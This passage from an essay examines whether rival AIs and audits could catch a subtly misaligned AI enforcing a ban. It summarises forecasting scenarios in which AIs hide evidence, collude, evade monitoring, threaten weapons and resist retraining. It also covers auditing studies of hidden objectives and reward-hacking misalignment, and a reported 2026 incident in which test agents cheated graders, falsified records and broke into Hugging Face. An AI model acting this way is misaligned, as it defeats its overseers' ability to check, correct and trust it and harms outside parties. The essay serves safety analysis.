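A year before that paper, Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attacked this use of the principle. He first gives an example in which it works. One country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive country needs 50. If the more productive country specialises in buns and trades some for hot dogs, they can have the same food for 25 and 45 hours. But the arithmetic assumes that both countries continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that the principle didn't save horses from the glue factory once people had cars, because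 a horse's work isn't always worth its hay, and that it didn't guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, adds that comparative advantage depends on a worker being unable to do two jobs at once. An AI that wants more zinc can start another copy of itself for only the cost of running it. If AI did most work as cheaply as it now writes routine advertising copy, he argues, comparative advantage would still hold, but human wages would be 10,000 times below the minimum wage. Even at that wage, slow human workers could be more trouble to an employer than they are worth.

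Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, estimates how large the human contribution might be. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, so no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, and a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴ operations a second for all the computers in the economy. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

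Workers in Thompson's model don't starve. Wages stay positive, and their total is at least as high as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He says this guarantee no longer holds if the economy also runs short of something else, such as land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand the supply. He also assumes competitive markets in which people keep what they earn. An AI that could take their land would need a reason to leave them alone other than one part in 10²⁶ of its income. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* applies the same worry to whole societies, which may have less incentive to care about people once AI replaces their labour.

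In its early years, an executor might need people for work such as running power stations and repairing data centres. Its encompassing interest would then be real but temporary, and a patient AI could prepare for when it no longer needed them.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, but might harm them as a side effect of its work, for example by polluting. He suggests people could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

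### Whether rivals compete

The value of being able to leave depends on the AIs competing. Suppose two of them each rule half the population and agree to take 40 a period instead of 10. Either could break the agreement by charging slightly less and attracting everyone, which would bring in about 80 for one period. After that, competition would hold both of them to 10. Keeping the agreement is better if

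40/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which requires a discount factor of about 0.57. An AI patient enough to stop at 10 under competition needs 0.9, so it could easily keep this agreement. With ten AIs, breaking it would bring in about 400, and keeping it would require a discount factor of about 0.92. Having many rivals therefore protects people better than having two.

Rival AIs may be difficult to count. Kulveit notes that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so ten services in ten countries might all be running one AI. People who switched services would then still be under the same ruler. To leave, people also have to know that they would be better off elsewhere, and Kulveit expects that AIs far more capable than people could change what people want, as parents do with a five-year-old. Such an AI might not need to take less from people to keep them.

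Competition can also do damage. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models markets in which people can't fully observe what AI systems do. In the model, machines that promote themselves upset every efficient arrangement, and the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. Olson's bandit argument also supports the mandate's defenders, because uncoordinated theft leaves people with so little reason to produce that they are better off under one thief. Rivals help most when each has a secure territory and people can see how it behaves. The AI projects that a mandate is meant to stop may meet neither condition.

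### Whether an AI that cares nothing for people is a fair comparison

Thompson's AI gives human welfare no weight, which makes his test a hard one. A subtly misaligned executor would probably care about people to some extent, and even a little concern could do a lot to protect them. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI collecting sunlight would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth's share, but he expects an indifferent one to take it anyway, just as a man with $170 billion doesn't hand a stranger $77. Keeping everyone alive would take only about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts a person, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI want to do it. If an executor's designers had got its goals nearly right, though, they would presumably have managed at least this much, so its errors should usually be less deadly than those of Thompson's AI.

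In another way, the subtly misaligned executor is harder to restrain. A thief who wants zinc stops stealing when theft is no longer profitable. An executor that mistakes a hospital's computers for a rival project isn't trying to profit from the hospital, so it won't be deterred by the prospect that the hospital might move or produce less next year. It will stop if somebody convinces it of its mistake or prevents it from acting.

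An executor may even want people to be less productive, because productive people can build AI. Suppose the computer industry yields 40 a period in taxes but has a 5 percent chance each period of producing a rival, which the executor counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the tax revenue, so the executor closes the industry. A more patient executor would do the same, because the calculation is the same every period.

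Thompson's model also leaves out the possibility that rivals could help people find out what is wrong with the AI's goals. In the model, rivals limit how much the AI takes, but its goals never change. This omission may not matter much for an AI that cares nothing about people. But if the goals of the AI enforcing the mandate are nearly right, a rival able to identify the fault could make it possible to repair.

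## Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project: a rival exposes an AI, and an AI enforces a treaty

A rival does identify the fault in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story of about 6,000 words by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It reworks the group's longer story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which imagines one American company well ahead of its domestic competitors and has two endings.

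Scenarios can show how a mechanism might work from beginning to end and where it might fail. They are not evidence that the mechanism will work that way, because the writers choose what happens. In the 2026 scenario, for example, a peace deal holds largely because the main author found that easier to model than a collapse into world war.

### Two AIs test each other

In the 2026 scenario, the American company OpenBrain is a month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and the Chinese company DeepCent is over six months behind. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph improve their AIs by letting them reason in "neuralese", which people can't read. Elaris finds that this makes misbehaviour harder to catch, so it keeps to readable text and falls further behind.

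A hospital network has NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster, and weeks later four patients die of overdoses, which brings the first fault to light. Neuro-2 had identified the risk but hadn't told the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed and never included the conditions that caused the overdoses, so this is close to subtle misalignment.

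NeuroMorph withdraws the AI and raises the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 4 to 9 percent. It has particular success with "deception probes", which flag suspicious patterns of activity inside an AI. Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, the AI that will expose OpenBrain's system. Elara-3 reasons in neuralese without the earlier misbehaviour.

OpenBrain spends 3 percent of its computing power on safety. It builds Agent-4, an AI that surpasses human experts in many fields and has long-term goals opposed to its makers'. OpenBrain's researchers describe the evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other.

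The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of each AI the other's complete memory and output logs. Within a week the copies have run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. They decode each other's neuralese, give each other real tasks while watching for sabotage, and look inside each other for signs of intentional deception.

Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, and it defends itself by pointing to Elara-3's own most suspicious actions. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, but they conclude that an AI misaligned in this way could probably protect its goals from further training, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new one by different methods.

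The President's stated reason for shutting down Agent-4 is that it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", but having another AI, Elara-3, makes the decision easier. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls. Agent-4 later reflects that the United States and China had less to lose by giving it up, because they were the only countries with a viable alternative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned Agent-4 would do 100 units of harm if it kept running. Shutting it down would do 30 units of harm if another AI could take over its work and 70 if none could. To minimize expected harm, a government should shut it down if the probability of misalignment is above 0.3 in the first case or 0.7 in the second. If ambiguous tests put the probability at 0.55, the government should shut it down only if it has a replacement, so a rival can help by providing one even when its tests are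 inconclusive.

### If Agent-4 had held a mandate

Suppose that in September 2027 the government had given Agent-4 a mandate to remove OpenBrain's rivals, starting with Elaris Labs. The 2026 scenario contains no such mandate, and this is only an inference from it. By late October there would have been no Elara-3 to run the tests. OpenBrain's researchers could still have written their memo, and somebody could still have leaked it. But the government would have had to judge the memo with the help of human experts and older AIs, none of which could keep up with Agent-4. It would also have had no comparable AI to replace Agent-4.

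Investigators would also have had no reason to treat a break-in at Elaris as a warning sign. And Agent-4 wouldn't have needed to cast doubt on Elara-3, because it could have destroyed Elara-3 under orders before anyone thought of a test.

Agent-4 hides its hostility, so its case differs from subtle misalignment. A slightly misaligned AI might not tamper with its logs, and a rival could then examine accurate records. But the rival would have much less to find, and officials might not think a small discrepancy justified giving up their best AI.

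A defender of the mandate could object that this variant gives it to the wrong AI. If Elara-3 had received the mandate and carried it out peacefully, the world would have avoided the confrontation later in the story. But a government would probably give it to the most capable AI, which at that point is Agent-4. OpenBrain leads partly because it takes risks that Elaris avoids. If caution slows developers down, giving the mandate to the leading developer's AI will tend to favour less cautious developers.

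Kokotajlo and colleagues give the defender a better argument, because in their story Agent-4 gets caught without a rival's help. OpenBrain's older AI, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though they had been sabotaging it. A committee of company leaders and officials, given the same evidence in both endings, votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending.

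After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, saved in different weeks, about Agent-4's earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers eventually learn that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it planned to use to make its successor loyal to it.

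This method doesn't require a rival AI, so operators could use it on an executor with a mandate if they were willing to investigate. In the story, they act after a leak and under intense public pressure, and much of the expertise comes from outside the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4 at this stage.

### When rivals join forces

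A rival can't serve as a check on an AI if it would rather conspire with it than report what it finds. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself in early October, before the tests begin. DeepCent has its own AI, Deep-1, study the copy.

Deep-1 is in an excellent position to expose Agent-4, but it is misaligned too. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, so they make themselves dependent on each other by spreading hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout DeepCent's operations.

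This alliance weakens the effect of the American tests. Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the published results, and it encourages them to doubt that Agent-4 is misaligned. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution. It loses little by doing so, because Deep-2, an upgraded Deep-1, is almost as capable. But Agent-4 has already smuggled copies of itself to computers elsewhere.

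Adding more AIs raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but also the chance that several are misaligned and can conspire. If there are three AIs, each with the 10 percent chance of being aligned that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The probability that at least two are misaligned is about 0.97. If each AI instead had a 50 percent chance of being aligned, these probabilities would be 0.875 and 0.5. Rivals are therefore a much better check if alignment often succeeds. Two misaligned AIs with different goals won't necessarily cooperate, though.

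The scenario's main author is unsure whether having more kinds of powerful AI would be good or bad overall. He thinks aligned AIs have an advantage in arguments because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do", and that people who recognise them will help them. But misaligned AIs can break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission. If attacking is easier than defending in some important field, such as biological weapons, they can exploit that.

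### How the AIs reach a deal

In November, Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin using it for low-stakes tasks. Many later put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Elsewhere, it hacks into military software.

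Meanwhile, the President uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. This helps Elara-3 catch up with the Chinese, but it leaves no other leading American AI to test Elara-3. The transfer works out well because Elara-3 is aligned. If Elara-3 had a subtle fault, the kind of check that exposed Agent-4 would no longer be there to catch it.

By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of a successful takeover, and they expect their position to weaken as Elara-3 improves. Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. When the United States retaliates with restraint, the two AIs give up on provoking a wider war and contact Elara-3 directly, without human monitoring.

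Deep-2 and Agent-4 threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered, and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. They would probably lose a war, but Elara-3 is anxious to avoid the deaths it would cause, so it accepts less than its strength might have won. Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which sees no better option. The other two AIs tell their governments only about an arms control treaty.

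Enforcement is crude at first. Countries turn off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train an AI on them. Inspectors watch the data centres that stay open, and intelligence agencies search for hidden ones. These measures do great economic damage and require stifling surveillance.

As a lasting solution, the three AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and their secret division of space. It runs on new chips that can't run anything else, and by the end of 2028 it is running on most of the world's AI chips. A "speed limit" on AI development then replaces the complete ban.

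Consensus-1 is an executor, since its job includes stopping people from building more powerful AI too quickly. Even its superhuman designers aren't entirely confident that they have given it the goals they intended. The design works in the story, but if they had made a small mistake, they could have done little about it once most of the world's chips ran Consensus-1.

### Consensus-1 in the two earlier endings

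The AI Futures Project had already used Consensus-1 in both endings of the 2025 story. In all three versions, AIs negotiate the real terms among themselves, but the results are very different.

| | Race ending (2025) | Slowdown ending (2025) | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs Consensus-1 | American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | An aligned American AI and two misaligned ones |
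| Which people know the real terms | None | The White House | The highest levels of the US government |
| Whose interests it serves | Those of the two AIs | Mostly those of the United States, with the Chinese AI taking a smaller share of space | Those of the United States and its allies, for a quarter of space, and of the two AIs for the rest |
| What happens to people | Consensus-1 kills them in 2030 | They survive under a world government that the United States controls | They survive, but lose three quarters of space |

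The misalignment that leads to the race ending starts small. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned but inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Agent-3 is honest only about things that its training could check. It isn't plotting against anyone and makes some effort to align Agent-4, but it can't tell well enough whether that effort is succeeding. Agent-4 does plot, and it builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 and the Chinese AI then design Consensus-1 as a compromise between themselves.

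The fault grows mostly between generations, as each AI passes on a worse version to the next. An executor that must stay ahead of every new kind of chip and hidden project would probably need upgrades too, and each upgrade could make a fault worse. Goertzel's nanny avoids some of this danger because its intelligence can change only slowly.

In the race ending, only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing. It recognises the strategy because it would do the same if it could. But it doesn't warn anyone, because it has more to gain from an agreement with Agent-5. Each AI then convinces its own country that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race begins.

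By 2029 the two countries are desperate to end their arms race. The AIs propose a common successor, Consensus-1, whose goal will be for both countries to flourish, and people accept it because it promises to end the race. International monitors watch the United States replace its chips, and China follows a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm that the new chips are running Consensus-1, but they can't verify its goals.

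It serves its parent AIs and has no rival. It waits unusually long before turning on people, because gaining more power makes success more certain. Meanwhile, diseases and poverty disappear, and most people conclude that someone has solved alignment.

In the slowdown ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American AI, Safer-4, is honest, but the story still ends with a secret deal. Safer-4 strongly suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove this if China lets them examine DeepCent-2, but China suspects a trick. The diplomats then offer tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese AIs build and run the tests. DeepCent-2 passes, and the diplomats wonder whether it sabotaged the tests.

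Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't solve this problem. China wouldn't trust one that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. A rival's warning helps only if the people who hear it trust the rival or can check the claim. A mandate would make the executor every other project's enemy, so those projects' warnings about it would be easy to dismiss.

DeepCent-2 privately admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China, and the two AIs negotiate a secret treaty and a public "decoy". Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the decoy. Both countries agree because their AIs convince them that each can verify the other's compliance, because the speed of progress has alarmed people, and because the public wants a deal. China's leaders learn the truth around 2030, when their own AI helps overthrow them.

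### An enforcer that nobody can change

In the slowdown ending, the designers give Consensus-1 a primary goal of enforcing the treaty, which overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. If either America or China could retrain it alone, the other would have no reason to trust it. But the design also gives up corrigibility, so neither country could correct a fault in the AI. An enforcer could in principle accept changes that both countries approve, though Kokotajlo and colleagues don't include such a rule. Even then, the countries would need to agree that a fault existed, and the one that benefited from it might refuse.

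Replacing the chips gradually makes backing out dangerous. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a country that breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. Once most of the chips run the new AI, they also help to find hidden data centres.

This is a clever way for countries to cooperate without trusting each other, but it would punish a country trying to escape a faulty enforcer as severely as one trying to cheat. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that designing such an enforcer is impossible today and would become easy once people could align superintelligence. Their method therefore depends on people having already solved alignment, and an executor is dangerous because they might not have.

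### Objections to the scenarios

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the cooperation between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI implausible because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. If this is right, rivals are a more dependable check than the race ending suggests. The 2026 scenario at least explains why Agent-4 and Deep-1 can't easily betray each other, whereas in the race ending the AIs simply agree. Gatlen also expects several leading American companies instead of one, and thinks Agent-4 might hesitate to build a successor whose goals it couldn't be sure of.

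Readers of the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project also questioned the deal. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had terrible weapons while trying to hide them. The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States mysteriously gave up its advantage. Another thought the government would never destroy Agent-4 and would secretly keep it as a weapon. In that case, the operators would have kept using the AI even after the test exposed its fault.

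This second reader also expected Consensus-1 to make decisions too complicated for the human committee to audit, so its members could only approve them. A commenter on a copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on the forum LessWrong imagined Consensus-1 enforcing property rights with robot police. If both are right, people who thought Consensus-1 had misread the treaty would face armed robots and be unable to show where the mistake was.

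One reader of the AI Futures Project scenario doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anything, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before the public reacted as strongly as it does in the scenario. This may be too pessimistic, but the scenario does need the hospital deaths to prepare the public and the government for the leaked memo. Without them, the AIs might not have been ordered to test each other.

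Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 story, finds the 2026 one a bit too fast and too optimistic. He says the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. But he takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. The 2026 scenario's main author is more hopeful about alignment than his colleagues, and says this is partly why Elaris succeeds.

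Kokotajlo and colleagues say of the 2025 story that "much of this is guesswork". They are unsure what Agent-4 would want, and think it might well care about people to some extent. They chose the events of the slowdown ending so that people stay in control, and say that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. They present both endings as forecasts and recommend neither.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the team would prefer to happen. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the arrangement reversible.

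## Finding a hidden fault in practice: auditing experiments and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In the AI Futures Project's stories, people discover Agent-4's goals, but the writers chose that outcome. Researchers have begun to measure how often people can find hidden faults in real models. They deliberately train a fault into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. An executor's operators would have to attempt the same kind of audit before giving it any power, but they would be looking for a fault that nobody had planted.

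### A fault planted on purpose

The best-known trial comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to cater to some of them. It began to cater to others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. They also trained it not to admit any of this.

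Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used tools for looking inside the model. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model.

An executor's operators would have everything the successful teams had. A rival developer or a foreign government would usually be in the position of the team that failed, unless the operators gave it the same access. But the searches had an advantage that operators may lack, because some of the training documents described the odd preferences in plain words. A fault that arises by accident leaves no such description.

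### Audits carried out by AI

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that knows a model's fault can't audit that model again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI as the auditor and gave it 56 models to examine. They trained each of 14 faults into models, using either conversations that demonstrated the fault or documents that described it. Some faults are easy to see, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also taught the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

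The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had another AI write varied opening passages, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools for looking inside the target did less well. One meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because it produced false confessions.

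The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired its fault. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 percent on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. An executor would probably pick up a fault from behaviour that its training rewarded, which seems closer to learning from demonstrations.

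One of the faults was scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which would matter in an AI that enforces a ban. In one version of this model, the auditor found the fault in only 1 of 16 runs when it had no tool except chat. Those runs produced 160 guesses, of which perhaps one was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognise it because they already knew the fault, but operators would not know it and would have to investigate all 160. Other tools did much better on the same model, and with two of them the auditor found the fault in 15 of 16 runs.

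The auditor also found different faults with different tools. Using chat, it identified that some models deferred to users who were wrong in 17 of 64 runs. That rose to 41 of 64 when it also had records from Petri, a program that stages long conversations with a model. But Petri's records made it worse at finding an excessive concern for animals, which it identified in 60 runs without the records and 37 with them. When the auditor read the records, it asked far fewer questions. This is an argument for several independent auditors instead of one auditor with every tool, and a mandate reduces the number of people able to do the work independently.

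Good evidence didn't always help either. Petri's summaries described quite directly how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

A more capable auditor might do better than Haiku, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. Their models could decline to confess but could not otherwise interfere with the auditor.

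### Good behaviour in chat

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a fault that developed without anyone planting it directly. They gave a model trained only to predict text documents about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used rewards to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

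The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

They then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chatbot-style questions. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps on its own using software tools. The misalignment was too severe to call subtle, but the chat-like tests missed it, just as they would miss a subtle fault. An executor's job is entirely agentic, so good behavior in conversation would be weak evidence of how it would do that job.

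Several remedies worked. The wider misalignment didn't develop if the model never learned to cheat, and safety training on a greater variety of tasks also helped. A stranger remedy, "inoculation prompting", was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that learning to cheat teaches a model to act against its makers' wishes in general only when they haven't permitted the cheating.

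A defender of the mandate could take some comfort from this, because an executor with permission to break into computers needn't become untrustworthy in everything else by learning to do it. But the permission doesn't help if the executor is wrong about whose computers it should break into.

The experiment can't establish how often ordinary training goes wrong like this, because MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks that were vulnerable to it. Eight months later, an accident at another company provided some evidence from training that wasn't set up as an experiment.

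### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a copy of a model that uses a computer to work on a task by itself. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, and OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack anyone outside the company.

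The most detailed account of their behaviour comes from two researchers at METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

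Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. The agents started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had one that worked for every task.

It would have earned the agents full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

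Earlier accounts gave a simpler motive. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report on the incident thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues base their different reading on the agents' written reasoning, in which many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test. Their score left out Hugging Face's interests, and they sacrificed them much as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices whatever its proxy omits.

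The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others.

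This is some evidence against the hope that one AI will expose another, but nearly all of these agents were copies of the same model, with the same training and presumably the same fault. A rival company's AI would be a better test, and none was present.

OpenAI traced the behaviour back to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that over the training runs behind the breach, agents increasingly cheated and probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. This resembles the start of the process that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. It doesn't seem to have gone as far, since OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated graders.

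### Who noticed what

Signs of trouble had appeared at OpenAI for weeks before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's chronology with the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
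| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents taking the ExploitGym test | The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After a breakdown, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
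| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a worried customer |
| 19 July | An alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems | Responders began to stop the tests, not yet knowing of any link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

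Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is the last step. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't grasp its significance when they let testing resume. Each event had an innocent-looking explanation, because the agents were in a test that called for hacking.

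Hugging Face had no such explanation available. It only needed to notice that somebody was inside its systems without permission. It cut off the intruders and published a warning while OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face, the victim, acted as an external check should, without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

Hugging Face deserves only part of the credit, though. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials themselves. They would probably have uncovered much of what happened without the public announcement. Hugging Face also didn't stop the attack at its height. Most of the agents had already shut down early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

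OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read what a model writes while it reasons. It says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it's plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, even though they went to great lengths to disguise their actions. Perhaps they didn't expect a grader to read their reasoning. An AI that did expect it might write more carefully, and one that reasoned in the AI Futures Project's "neuralese" would produce no text for the monitors to read.

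### Outsiders investigate

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work at its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. Most of the records were far too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

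GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues didn't notice for some time, and it often took the side of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and gave the change a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Operators investigating an executor would have no comparable outside AI to turn to instead.

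OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify action records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, who are outside OpenAI, found falsified actions in about 7 percent of the records they examined, although every case they found was a small and fairly obvious test. The two statements may concern different logs, but they give rather different impressions of how far the agents got.

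OpenAI also limited what the outsiders could investigate. It chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw came from the last week. They had agreed not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI had responded, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

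METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. The Anthropic trial of 2025 gives this request some support, because only the teams with that kind of access succeeded.

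Companies may not willingly agree to outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cites Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, who has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to make these audits compulsory.

### If the agents had held a mandate

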